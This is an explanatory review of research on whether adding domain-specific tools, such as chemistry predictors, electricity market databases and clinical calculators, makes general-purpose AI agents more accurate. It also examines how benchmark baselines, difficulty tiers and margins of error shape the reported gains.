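# Do domain-specific tools make a general-purpose AI agent more accurate without retraining, and does the gain last on hard tasks?

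## Agents, tools and how the gain is measured

A language model on its own answers from its weights, the numbers set by training. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until it gives an answer. Many of these actions are calls to tools, which are programs that take arguments from the agent (such as a search phrase, a date or a chemical formula) and return output for it to read. General tools, such as web search, a browser, a calculator, a command shell or code execution, are useful in almost any field. Domain tools, such as a program that predicts the product of a chemical reaction or a database of electricity tariffs, serve a single field.

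Developers can add domain tools to a general-purpose model without retraining it, by changing only the tools, the instructions or the surrounding software. Researchers have to test whether this makes the agent more accurate and whether the improvement lasts on long and difficult tasks, and the answer depends a good deal on what they compare the agent with.

### The loop, on one question

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting", described the loop that many agents still run. Each pass has a thought, an action and an observation. The thought is reasoning that the model writes out. It doesn't affect the outside world, but it joins the text that the model reads before its next step. The action is a tool call, which software outside the model carries out. The observation is what the tool returns.

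*How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark Energy Evals to test agents that have a market database. One question is what the monthly average day-ahead price was at ERCOT's Houston hub in 2023. ERCOT runs the power grid and wholesale market for most of Texas. The day-ahead price is the hourly price that an auction sets the day before delivery, and a hub is a trading point whose price represents a group of locations. The right answer is twelve numbers, one for each month. The two runs below are invented, but the web pages and tool names in them are real.

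An agent with only web search and a browser begins with the thought that it needs day-ahead prices for the Houston hub for all of 2023. Its first action is to search for them, and the observation is a list of links. The agent opens one that leads to ERCOT's own price page. The daily day-ahead prices there go back only thirty days, so they don't cover 2023, but the page also has an entry for historical load zone and hub prices. An agent that spots this entry still has to download the file, pick out the Houston rows and average 8,760 hourly prices by month, which is almost impossible without a code tool.

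An agent could also go wrong much earlier, while looking for the data. A search might turn up Potomac Economics' *ERCOT IMM Monthly Report to PUCT* (2024), a market monitor's report to the Texas utility regulator with monthly average day-ahead prices for 2023. Its averages cover either the whole of ERCOT, weighted by consumption, or load zones, the areas in which buyers settle for the power they use. Houston has both a load zone and a hub, and their prices can be nearly the same. For the first quarter-hour of 22 January 2026, ERCOT's *Real-Time Settlement Point Prices Display* (2026) lists $30.20 for the hub and $30.23 for the zone, though these are real-time prices, which would also be the wrong series. An agent that copies the wrong column gets a plausible answer and no error message.

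Now give the same model the database. It thinks that it should find the right table, calls `show_tables`, and reads a list of names. It calls `describe_table` on the likeliest one and reads the column headings. Then it calls `run_query` with something like this, where the table and column names are made up:

```sql
SELECT month, AVG(price)
FROM day_ahead_prices
WHERE location = 'HB_HOUSTON' AND year = 2023
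GROUP BY month
```

The observation is twelve rows, which the agent reports. The database is a structured tool, meaning one with typed inputs and outputs that returns an exact record or a computed value instead of text to search through. It did the filtering and averaging, so the model had less to get wrong. The model could still have queried the load zone by mistake and received twelve equally well-formed numbers.

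### Tool descriptions and the Model Context Protocol

A model can only call a tool that it knows about, so the software puts a description of each tool into the text that the model reads. The description has a name, a sentence or two on what the tool is for, and a list of arguments with their types. For an invented tool that looks up hub prices, it might be:

```json
{
  "name": "get_hub_prices",
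  "description": "Hourly electricity prices at an ERCOT hub, in $/MWh",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "hub": { "type": "string",
               "enum": ["HB_HOUSTON", "HB_NORTH", "HB_SOUTH", "HB_WEST"] },
      "market": { "type": "string", "enum": ["day_ahead", "real_time"] },
      "year": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["hub", "market", "year"]
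  }
}
```

The types here limit what the model can request. It has to choose between day-ahead and real-time prices, and it cannot ask for the load zone by mistake, because the zone is not a permitted value. By contrast, the example database tool in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) takes both a region and a query as free text, so a query for the wrong series passes the type check.

The format of that description comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification for connecting models to outside programs. MCP standardises how the agent's software communicates with a server that offers tools. The software can request a list of tools with their descriptions, or call a tool by name with its arguments. The server returns the result as text or other content, or as a structured value, which must match the tool's output schema if it has one. Errors also have a standard form.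 If the model supplies a departure date in the past, the server can return a message identifying the problem, and the model can correct the date and try again.

MCP has made tools very easy to add to an agent, but it does not determine which tools the agent should have, how good their descriptions are, or when the model should call them. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) report in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* that the main MCP software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. The version they announced drops sessions from the protocol. A tool that needs continuity between calls, such as a shopping basket, can return an identifier, but the model then has to keep track of it over a long task and pass it back with each call.

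### Adding tools and training for them

In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues did not change the weights of PaLM-540B, a large Google model. They put a few worked examples of the loop into its prompt. They used six for HotpotQA, where each question needs two or more Wikipedia passages, and three for Fever, where the task is to verify claims. The model could search Wikipedia for an entity, look up a string on the page, or finish with an answer.

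Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, instead trained the model to use tools. They prompted GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to insert possible calls to a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system into ordinary web text. They ran the calls and used the model's error in predicting the next stretch of text to decide which ones helped, so no human judge was needed. They kept a call if the error with the call and its result was lower, by at least a set threshold, than both the error with no call and the error with the call but no result. Then they trained GPT-J further on the text containing the calls they kept.

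Toolformer completed factual statements better than the best version of GPT-J without tools, by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 percentage points on three test sets. The comparison was careful, with baselines that included GPT-J further trained on the same text without the tool calls, and the finished Toolformer with its calls switched off. But Toolformer had been trained to use these five tools, while a model given a tariff database for the first time has not been trained to use it.

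ReAct also shows how much practice matters. When Yao and colleagues tried four methods on HotpotQA with two smaller versions of PaLM, prompting for the loop gave the worst results, but the loop gave the best results once the models had been trained on just 3,000 worked examples. "Without retraining" is less clear-cut for commercial models, since their developers now train them to call tools in general before release. Adding a particular database to such a model still counts as "without retraining", because the model's weights don't change to accommodate it.

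Adding tools usually means rewriting the prompt too, so a gain in accuracy can come from the new examples in the prompt rather than from the tools. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's results in AlfWorld, a text game of household tasks, to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and found no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions.

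### Gain, baseline and headroom

The gain from a set of tools is the agent's accuracy with them minus its accuracy in a baseline, in percentage points. Ideally, the model and the tasks are the same in both. Most of the confusion about the gain comes from the baseline.

In ReAct, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. On Fever, the agent with Wikipedia got 60.9% right, 4.6 points more than the 56.3% the same model got by reasoning step by step without tools. Yao and colleagues also ran a stronger baseline without tools, in which the model reasons through each question 21 times and the most common answer wins. That got 60.4%, which reduces the gain to half a point. On HotpotQA, the agent did worse than both baselines, with 27.4% against 29.4% for a single reasoning attempt and 33.4% for the vote. Part of the reason may be that an agent loses accuracy when it must follow a calling format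 and manage extra steps. Yao and colleagues noticed that alternating between reasoning and tool calls made the model's reasoning less flexible, and that the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

With domain tools there is a further choice, because the baseline may already have general tools. Suppose one model scores as follows on one set of tasks (the numbers are invented):

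| Tools available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| General tools only | 45% |
| Domain tools only | 40% |
| General and domain tools | 55% |

Domain tools raise accuracy by 20 points when the agent otherwise has no tools, and by 10 points when it already has general tools. Replacing the general tools with domain tools lowers accuracy by 5 points. All three figures are correct, but someone who compared an agent with both sets of tools to one with none could report a gain of 35 points, 25 of which the general tools would provide on their own.

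Published benchmarks measure the gain against different baselines. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that have scientific tools with the same models without tools. Its environment also offers Python, so the difference is not due to domain tools alone. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses web search as the baseline, which is a harder test of what domain tools add.

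Headroom is the share of tasks that the baseline gets wrong, and it is the most that any tool could add. An agent that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, however good the tool. Tools can also spoil answers that were right before. So if a is the baseline accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the tools fix and b the share of right answers that they break, then

gain = f × (1 − a) − b × a.

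If a = 90% on easy tasks, and tools correct half of the wrong answers but make 5% of the right answers wrong, the gain is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 points. If a = 10% on hard tasks, and tools correct only a tenth of the wrong answers but still make 5% of the right answers wrong, the gain is 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 points. The gain is seventeen times as large on the hard tasks, even though the tools correct a much smaller share of the wrong answers.

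Ratios make gains even harder to compare. Suppose tools raise accuracy from 40% to 50% on one benchmark and from 5% to 10% on another. The first gain is 10 percentage points, or ten more correct answers per hundred tasks, and the second is half that. As a ratio, though, the second gain is larger, because accuracy doubles there and rises by only a quarter on the first benchmark. Ratios are also sensitive to chance when the baseline is low. If the agent without tools had got two more of a hundred tasks right by luck on the second benchmark, the doubling would have been a rise of 43%. A report that accuracy doubled should therefore also give the baseline.

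### Tiers and error bars

Testing whether the gain lasts on hard tasks requires deciding which tasks are hard. Benchmark authors sort tasks into difficulty classes, called tiers, and their methods vary.

Some studies grade difficulty by the number of steps a task takes. Shen and colleagues use three tiers: up to three steps, four to seven, and eight or more. This measure is objective, but a long task can consist of simple lookups, and a short one can require an obscure fact. Other studies rely on expert judgement. Akinpelu and colleagues had energy practitioners write tasks at three levels. The easiest require direct retrieval from a named source, and the hardest require modelling that draws on several sources. These levels better match what a professional would call hard, but they are harder for others to reproduce.

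Benchmarks can also define difficulty by how often models fail. Shen and colleagues dropped candidate tasks that four leading models together got right more than half the time, and Du and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent limited to web search had failed. Removing tasks that a search agent can solve lowers the web-search baseline and leaves more room for improvement, so a gain on the remaining tasks is probably larger than it would be on the questions people actually ask. Such a filter also becomes outdated quickly as models improve.

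However the difficulty tiers are defined, accuracy nearly always falls from easy tasks to hard ones, but this does not by itself mean that tools help less on hard tasks. If tools raise accuracy from 60% to 80% on easy tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones, accuracy with tools is 50 points lower on the hard tasks, but the gain is 20 points in both tiers. If a study reports only the accuracy with tools for each tier, readers cannot tell whether the tools helped on hard tasks.

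The last difficulty is sample size. For an accuracy p on n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, the margin is 6 points either way on 243 tasks and 18 points on 30. Akinpelu and colleagues report similar margins, 5 to 7 points on their full set of 243 tasks and 8 to 16 on a subset of 30. In one category, their hard tier has three tasks, too few to support a conclusion.

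Testing the agent with and without tools on the same tasks makes the measured gain more precise, but not by a lot. If tools fix six tasks out of 30 and break one, the gain is 17 points, with a margin of error of about 16. The most important comparison, between the gain on easy tasks and the gain on hard ones, combines the errors of both. If each gain is uncertain by 10 points, the difference between them is uncertain by about 14. A modest drop in the gain from one difficulty tier to the next can easily be noise.

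### Three views of domain tools

One view is that domain tools should make an agent more accurate, even one that already has web search and code, because they supply data and methods that the model lacks. A second view is that a few general tools are enough, because a capable model can find the data with a browser and write the methods itself. A third is that agents are limited by orchestration, which means choosing tools, filling in their arguments, ordering the calls and combining the results. On this view, an agent can have every tool it needs and still fail on long tasks.

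## The case for domain tools: they supply data and methods the model lacks

Some answers, like the hourly prices at ERCOT's Houston hub, are records that a model can't derive by reasoning. Others depend on a computation that a model can't carry out in words. For example, chemists can predict the products of an unfamiliar reaction with a neural network trained on many known reactions, and a general-purpose model reasoning in words is a poor substitute for it.

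### Early evidence from chemistry

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for domain tools with an agent called ChemCrow, which runs GPT-4 in the ReAct loop with 18 tools. A few are general, such as web search and Python. Most are for chemistry, including tools that predict the product of a reaction, plan the steps for making a molecule, and check a substance against lists of chemical weapons and their precursors. Bran and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4 could not reliably multiply 12,345 by 98,765 or convert a chemical's systematic name into its structure, although ordinary software does both exactly.

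ChemCrow's tools let it do things that a model that only writes text cannot. It planned the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts and ran them in a robotic laboratory at IBM Research, and all four gave the intended compound. When the laboratory's software rejected a procedure, for example because it called for too little solvent, the agent revised the procedure until it passed. GPT-4 coordinated the tools, but the chemistry came from the tools themselves, and Bran and colleagues acknowledge that a person with access to them would probably have got the same result.

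The evidence on accuracy is much thinner, because Bran and colleagues tested ChemCrow on only 14 tasks. Four expert chemists rated its answers and those of GPT-4 without tools for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) gives the accuracy scores as 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. However, Bran and colleagues had designed the tasks to test the use of chemistry tools, and had told ChemCrow to prefer its tools to its own knowledge. GPT-4 also had no web access, so some of the difference may come from ChemCrow's general tools rather than its chemistry tools.

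GPT-4 did better than ChemCrow on some of the easier tasks, such as making paracetamol, where it could repeat a well-known procedure from its training data. ChemCrow's advantage was larger on complex or little-known molecules. We would expect this if tools fill gaps in the model's knowledge, since there are more gaps for obscure molecules. But 14 tasks are only weak evidence that the gain could grow with difficulty.

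### Large gains where a tool can produce the answer

In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test. They built an agent with 29 tools, of which four are general, 23 are for molecules and two are for reactions. They tested it with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing each with the same model reasoning step by step without tools. Both models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, so the scores without tools would probably be higher today.

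The specialised chemistry test used 50 questions from each of the 14 types of task in the SMolInstruct benchmark. Many questions use SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. For example, acetonitrile, a common solvent, is CC#N. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on seven of the 14 types. In the first five, an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly. The last column shows the scores of the best specialised programs that are not language models.

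| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Specialised program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES to systematic name | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 | 54 |
| SMILES to molecular formula | 8 | 100 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Product of a reaction | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 | 78 |
| Ingredients for a given product (retrosynthesis) | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Molecule from a description | 10 | 28 | 12 | 44 | 32 |
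| Does it have a given side effect? | 44 | 70 | 62 | 68 | 70 |
| Does it inhibit HIV? | 86 | 94 | 88 | 92 | 94 |

With 50 questions per task, the margin of error is around 13 points for most of these scores, so gains of 40 to 70 points are not due to chance. Claude's 6-point gain on side effects amounts to three questions and could easily be due to chance. On HIV, the models were already right on almost nine in ten questions, so they had little room to improve.

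The agent's scores are very close to those of the specialised programs. On reaction products, the two models differ by 10 points without tools and by 2 points with them, and both score about the same as the specialised program. In effect, the agent recognises which tool the question needs, passes it the molecule and reports the result. This produces a large gain, but the tool's accuracy limits the agent's. The agent gets 42% on retrosynthesis because its tool gets about 42%. Exact match is a harsh test there, as chemists can often make the same molecule in several ways. The agent beats the specialised program at naming molecules, probably because its naming tool can look up the molecule in PubChem, a large public database, and uses a neural network when it finds nothing.

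Some of the agent's tools may have been trained on the test questions. Yu and colleagues trained their own property predictors only on SMolInstruct's training questions, but they couldn't check what IBM had used to train its two reaction tools. A model of the same design as those tools, trained only on the training questions, had scored about the same as the agent, so any unfair advantage was probably small.

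The baseline has no tools, so web search and Python may account for part of the gain. Yu and colleagues also ran ChemCrow on the same questions with the same two models, which gives a rough idea of how much. ChemCrow has web search and Python but no tool that converts a structure into a systematic name, and it scored 2% on that task with either model. The general tools didn't help there, so the naming tool accounts for nearly all of the gain on that task.

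ChemCrow has no dedicated tool for molecular formulas either, but with GPT-4o it scored 88% on them, against 8% for GPT-4o alone. Working out a formula is mostly counting atoms, which a few lines of Python can do. With Claude, ChemCrow scored only 42%, so having Python did not guarantee that the agent would use it well. The two agents also differ in their prompts and search tools, so the comparison is less clean than an ablation. Still, it suggests that a domain tool helps most when the model can't easily write a replacement.

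### Losses on exam questions

Yu and colleagues then gave the same agent ordinary chemistry questions of the sort found in exams. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU chemistry (70, high school and college) | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| SciBench chemistry (223, college calculations) | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
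| GPQA chemistry (93, graduate level) | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

Tools lowered the score in five of the six comparisons. The exception is Claude on SciBench, and Yu and colleagues attribute that gain mainly to Python, which is a general tool. GPT-4o's loss on MMLU is only about seven questions out of 70, which is weak evidence on its own, but the losses on GPQA are of a similar size. A lack of room for improvement can't explain the GPQA losses, because GPT-4o got almost 60% of those questions wrong without tools.

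The losses also weren't consistently related to difficulty. On MMLU, GPT-4o lost 7 points on high-school questions and 12 on college ones, while Claude lost 10 on high-school questions and 3 on college ones.

A chemist reviewed the GPT-4o agent's errors on SMolInstruct and MMLU. On SMolInstruct, over 99% of the 102 errors came from the tools, mostly because the neural networks behind them predicted wrongly. On MMLU, over 90% of the 64 errors were in reasoning.

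In one MMLU question, the agent had to work out how far apart two carbon-13 signals are on a 600 MHz spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by the frequencies at which their atoms respond in a magnetic field. The agent took the difference between the signals in parts per million, used Python to multiply it by 600, and answered 30.7 kHz. Python multiplied correctly but could not detect that the agent had used the wrong frequency. The 600 MHz refers to hydrogen, and carbon-13 responds at about a quarter of that, so the right answer is 7.73 kHz.

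More tools can also produce more conflicting answers. When asked whether a certain compound was toxic, the agent first called a toxicity predictor, which estimated the probability at 7.85%. It then checked its PubChem search tool, got the opposite answer and went with that, although the predictor was right.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the model reasons less well when it also has to choose tools and interpret their output, and that the longer text it has to read may distract it. They didn't test this directly, but another of their results is consistent with it. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the Claude agent's MMLU score from 70.0% to 82.9%, above the 78.6% that Claude without tools scored with five examples. The GPT-4o agent also improved, to 75.7%, but stayed below the 79.0% that GPT-4o scored without tools. At least part of the loss, then, seems to come from the demands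 of using tools, which better instructions can reduce.

The exam results limit the case for domain tools but don't refute it. A tool that names molecules is little help with a question about which reactant runs out first. In practice, an agent gets some questions its tools can help with and some they can't, and in these tests it did not reliably fall back on its own knowledge when the tools were no help.

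### Market records and the energy benchmark

Electricity markets should suit domain tools well, because so many of the answers are records. The benchmark by Akinpelu and colleagues, from June 2026, also uses much newer models than the chemistry studies. It has 53 easy tasks, 112 medium ones and 78 hard ones. The tools fall into nine categories:

- a live data service for all the US wholesale electricity markets
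- a database of prices and other records for four of those markets
- utility tariffs
- regulators' case files
- a searchable collection of market reports and manuals
- simulated solar and wind output
- a program that optimises when a battery should charge and discharge
- weather data
- web search

The agents can also run Python and shell commands, which Akinpelu and colleagues list separately as system tools.

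One of the hard tasks shows why an analyst would want all this. The agent has to work out the most a four-hour battery in west Texas could cost per megawatt and still earn its owner a 13% annual return over 15 years, if the battery makes money only by buying power when it's cheap and selling when it's expensive. To do this, the agent needs to retrieve recorded prices from 2010 to 2024 and use the optimiser to find the best charging schedule within limits on efficiency and wear. It can then find the cost that gives a 13% return with a few lines of Python.

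A purely numerical answer has to fall within a set tolerance. Any other answer's score is the share of up to five expected facts that it contains. Three language models act as judges, and the final score is the median of theirs. Bran and colleagues had found that GPT-4 judged chemistry poorly, rating its own fluent but inaccurate answers above ChemCrow's. The judges here have a reference answer to compare with, which makes judging easier, but they can still make mistakes.

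With all the tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the full benchmark at 62%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 56%. To measure what the domain tools contribute, Akinpelu and colleagues chose 30 of the hardest tasks and ran all seven models on them with and without "selected domain-specific tools". The accuracies are percentages, with the reported margins of error.

| Model | Without the tools | With the tools | Gain in points |
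|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25 ± 12 | 48 ± 15 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 ± 13 | 54 ± 16 | 21 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 11 ± 8 | 28 ± 11 | 17 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 14 ± 8 | 28 ± 11 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 ± 8 | 25 ± 10 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 ± 12 | 38 ± 15 | 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11 ± 8 | 18 ± 10 | 7 |

Every model was more accurate with the tools, by 15 points on average. Accuracy at least doubled for Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek, but GPT-5.2 and Claude gained more points because they started from a higher baseline.

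The two ranges overlap for each model, which makes the size of the gain very uncertain but doesn't show that it is zero. If we treat the two runs as independent, which probably overstates the uncertainty a little, GPT-5.2 gained 23 ± 19 points and Gemini gained 13 ± 19. All seven models improved, which is reassuring, but they aren't seven separate experiments because they shared the same tasks.

A bigger problem is that the baseline is unclear. Akinpelu and colleagues identify the 30 tasks by number in the appendix, but they don't list the tools they removed or kept. They count web search among the nine domain-specific categories, but not Python or the shell. If they removed only market data, tariffs and similar tools, the table shows what domain tools add to an agent that can already search and write code, which is the relevant comparison. If they also removed web search, some of the gain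 comes from a general tool. The word "selected" suggests that some of the nine categories stayed, but not which ones.

The comparison is fair in at least one respect, because at least 14 of the 30 tasks are versions that Akinpelu and colleagues deliberately wrote without naming a source. Many tasks in the benchmark tell the agent to use "your ERCOT database", which it can't do once the database is removed. When the models had the full set of tools, they generally found the right one by themselves. Akinpelu and colleagues ran 61 pairs of tasks with and without a named source under those conditions, and naming the source made no consistent difference to accuracy. GPT-5.2 got 71% with a named source and 70% without, while Claude got 68% with and 72% without.

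Akinpelu and colleagues ran the GPT, Gemini and Claude models at a low reasoning setting to keep costs down. More reasoning could make the domain tools more useful if the models planned their tool calls better, or less necessary if the models got better at finding the data on the web. The table doesn't show which effect would be larger.

The results also can't show whether the gain lasts on hard tasks. All 30 tasks are medium or hard, so there are no easy ones for comparison, and Akinpelu and colleagues don't report the medium and hard tasks separately. The results do show that domain tools can help by more than a trivial amount on difficult work.

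Even with the full set of tools, including the battery optimiser, some models often failed to finish. On the 50 quantitative tasks, nearly all hard, DeepSeek V3.2 returned no useful answer 58% of the time and Kimi-K2.5 50% of the time, for reasons such as running out of steps or room for text.

### Medical tools and their baselines

One of the largest reported gains comes from cancer medicine. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 tools for oncology. Some detect genetic changes in a tumour from microscope slides, one outlines tumours on scans, and one looks up mutations in OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations and treatments. The agent also had web search, a calculator and a searchable collection of about 6,800 medical documents. For one fictional patient, it outlined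 the tumour on two scans from different dates and used the calculator to find that its area had grown by a factor of 2.14.

Ferber and colleagues wrote 20 such cases and a list of 109 items that the answers should cover, such as a particular combination of drugs. GPT-4 alone covered 30.3% of them and the agent covered 87.2%, a gain of 57 percentage points. The baseline was the same model with the same settings, reasoning step by step, but without tools or documents. The gain therefore includes any contribution from web search and the medical guidelines, which the study doesn't separate from that of the specialised tools.

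Part of the gain also follows from how the cases were built. The baseline model works only on text, so it couldn't process the scans or slides that many of the answers depended on. In some cases it replied that it couldn't solve the problem and gave hypothetical answers instead. The comparison is a fair illustration of the argument for domain tools, because real oncologists' decisions do depend on scans. But it partly tests whether having the patient's images helps, so a baseline that could read them directly would have been more informative.

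The sample is also small. The 109 points come from 20 cases, and points within the same case are not independent. Ferber and colleagues ran each case only once, and they call the work a proof of concept. According to *Precision oncology* (2026), a review of the field, theirs was still the only study with direct evidence for a truly autonomous agent in oncology.

Some of the same researchers have since built MIRA, a more ambitious agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) report that it correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases, against 78.1% for board-certified physicians with the same information and options. This comparison with physicians doesn't measure how much the tools add to the model.

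Clinical calculations provide a better-controlled test. Doctors use hundreds of formulas to turn measurements such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values into a dose or a risk score. In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, Goodell and colleagues (2025) compared three aids for a model doing these calculations: retrieval of relevant text, a code interpreter, and a dedicated calculator for each task. Across 10,000 trials, the dedicated calculators helped most, cutting wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% for agents based on Llama, Meta's family of open models.

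Goodell and colleagues describe these as 13-fold and 5.5-fold reductions, but Llama gained more in percentage points, 72 against 59 for GPT. GPT's gain would be roughly half as large if measured from an initial test on 48 kinds of calculation, in which ChatGPT got only about a third of its answers wrong.

The study is valuable because it compares the calculators with general tools as well as with no tools. A code interpreter gets the arithmetic right, but the model still has to remember the formula, including how many points each risk factor is worth. Retrieval can find the formula but leaves the model to apply it. A dedicated calculator supplies the formula and does the arithmetic, so the model only has to pick the right calculator and fill in the patient's values. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (2026) concludes from this result that,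 in general, validated tools should do exact calculations while the language model chooses the tool and explains the answer. This rule seems sensible for tasks like these, which need little more than one correct call. It's less clear how well it applies to a task with twenty calls, where each result affects the next.

It also matters who makes the tools. *AgentMD* (2025) describes a language model agent that built 2,164 clinical calculators from papers in PubMed, the main database of medical research, and then chose among them to answer questions about patients' risks. It got 87.7% right, against 40.9% for GPT-4. That is a large gain from domain tools, but the agent made them from published text and code, which an agent with web search and a code interpreter can also use. Such an agent could in principle build the calculator it needs when a question comes up.

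## The case for general tools: code and browsing are enough

An agent that can write medical calculators from published papers may not need to be given them. Some researchers think the same holds for most specialised work, because a capable model that can write and run code, search the web and use a browser can fetch the data and build the methods a task needs. In their view, hand-made tools hold the agent back because they cover only the operations their makers foresaw and need repair whenever the data or the software changes.

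People who think general tools are enough often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. A command shell is the usual example of a general tool. According to *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a shell, commands are easy to combine, make lasting changes and return text that the model can inspect, and they let the agent run tests to check its own work.

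### One set of tools for three kinds of work

Soni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, looked for the smallest set of general tools that works well on very different tasks. They started from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent with a shell, Python, a text editor and a browser that returned web pages only as text. Their version, OpenHands-Versa, adds screenshots of web pages with the buttons and links labelled, a web search service, and a converter that turns PDFs, slides and spreadsheets into text. Every ten steps, the software prompts the model to summarise its progress and plan its next steps.

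The same agent ran on three benchmarks. GAIA has questions for a general assistant, many of which need web research. SWE-Bench Multimodal has bugs in JavaScript libraries, often with a picture of the problem. The Agent Company simulates a software firm, with internal websites and colleagues to message. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed. The first row shows the best earlier agent with reproducible code on each benchmark.

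| Agent | Model | GAIA | SWE-Bench Multimodal | The Agent Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agent | Varies | 49.8 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2 | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| OpenHands-Versa | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.2 | 31.3 | 30.9 |
| OpenHands-Versa | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.2 | 34.4 | 33.1 |

OpenHands-Versa beat the best earlier agent on all three benchmarks, but those agents ran on other models, and the one on The Agent Company was an older version of OpenHands. The fairest comparison is between OpenHands and OpenHands-Versa when both run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The extra general tools added 14 points on GAIA and almost 5 on The Agent Company, but made no real difference in bug fixing.

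The quality of a general tool also affects accuracy. On a separate set of GAIA questions, the agent answered 57.0% correctly with one search service and 64.2% with another that returned better summaries of the pages it found.

Soni and colleagues also conclude that specialised multi-agent systems do not carry over to other kinds of work. Their evidence is one system, OWL-roleplaying, which got 58.2% on that separate set of GAIA questions but completed only 4% of the tasks in The Agent Company. However, OWL used GPT-4o and o3-mini for those tasks. The older OpenHands completed 8.6% of the same tasks with GPT-4o and 24.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so most of the 29-point gap between OWL and OpenHands-Versa is probably due to the models.

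Many of the other specialised agents could not have attempted the benchmarks they weren't built for, because some coding agents have no browser and some research agents can't edit files or run JavaScript. This supports the case for broad tools. But none of the rival agents had domain-specific tools like a reaction predictor or a price database, so we can't tell from the results whether OpenHands-Versa would have gained from one.

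### Building models: plain code against ready-made functions

*BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (Hellin, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. In building information modelling (BIM), architects and engineers keep a digital model of a building that records its walls, doors and pipes and their properties. The main format for sharing these models, IFC, lets different programs store the same fact in different ways. A door's width may be stored under `Width`, `Rough Width`, `NominalWidth` or, in a German model, `Breite (B)`.

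The team had previously built an agent with 29 hand-written tools, such as one that lists all the elements of a given type. Of that agent's errors, 25% came from mistakes in the tools and 20% from tools that didn't exist. The new agent writes Python instead, runs it on the building model, reads the output and decides what to try next.

One question asked for the total volume of concrete in a building's walls, a figure the building model did not contain. Over 13 rounds, the agent identified which wall layers were concrete, computed the volume of the walls from their geometry, and used the thickness of the layers to work out how much of that volume was concrete. Several attempts failed, and it used the error messages to correct them. In another building, it discovered that the second floor was labeled "OK OG2", which a fixed tool searching for "Level 2" would have missed.

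Hellin and colleagues then tested whether extra help made this agent more accurate, using 514 questions and two Zhipu AI models, GLM 4.7 and the smaller GLM 4.5 Air. The hand-made tools were functions for common jobs, such as retrieving an element's properties. To generate tools automatically, a team of agents took reusable code from successful runs on a separate set of questions, turned it into functions, tested them and kept at most 16. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

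| Help for the agent | GLM 4.7 | GLM 4.5 Air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 25.7 |
| Documentation for the programming library | 56.6 | 30.6 |
| Hand-made tools | 55.4 | 15.4 |
| Automatically generated tools | 55.4 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of tools lowered GLM 4.7's accuracy by 0.6 points, or about three questions. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the tools could have helped or hurt slightly, but a gain like those in chemistry would have been obvious. Being able to explore mattered far more. When GLM 4.7 could write and run code only once per question, it got 19.1% right.

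GLM 4.5 Air did much worse with the hand-made tools. It called them repeatedly without making progress until it ran out of steps, and it failed to answer 50.6% of the questions, compared with 20.2% without the tools. Of the questions it did answer, it got about 31% right with the tools and 32% without, so almost all of the loss came from unfinished runs. The prompt told the agent to prefer ready-made functions to its own calls to the library, which may have made it harder for a weak model to stop using the tools.

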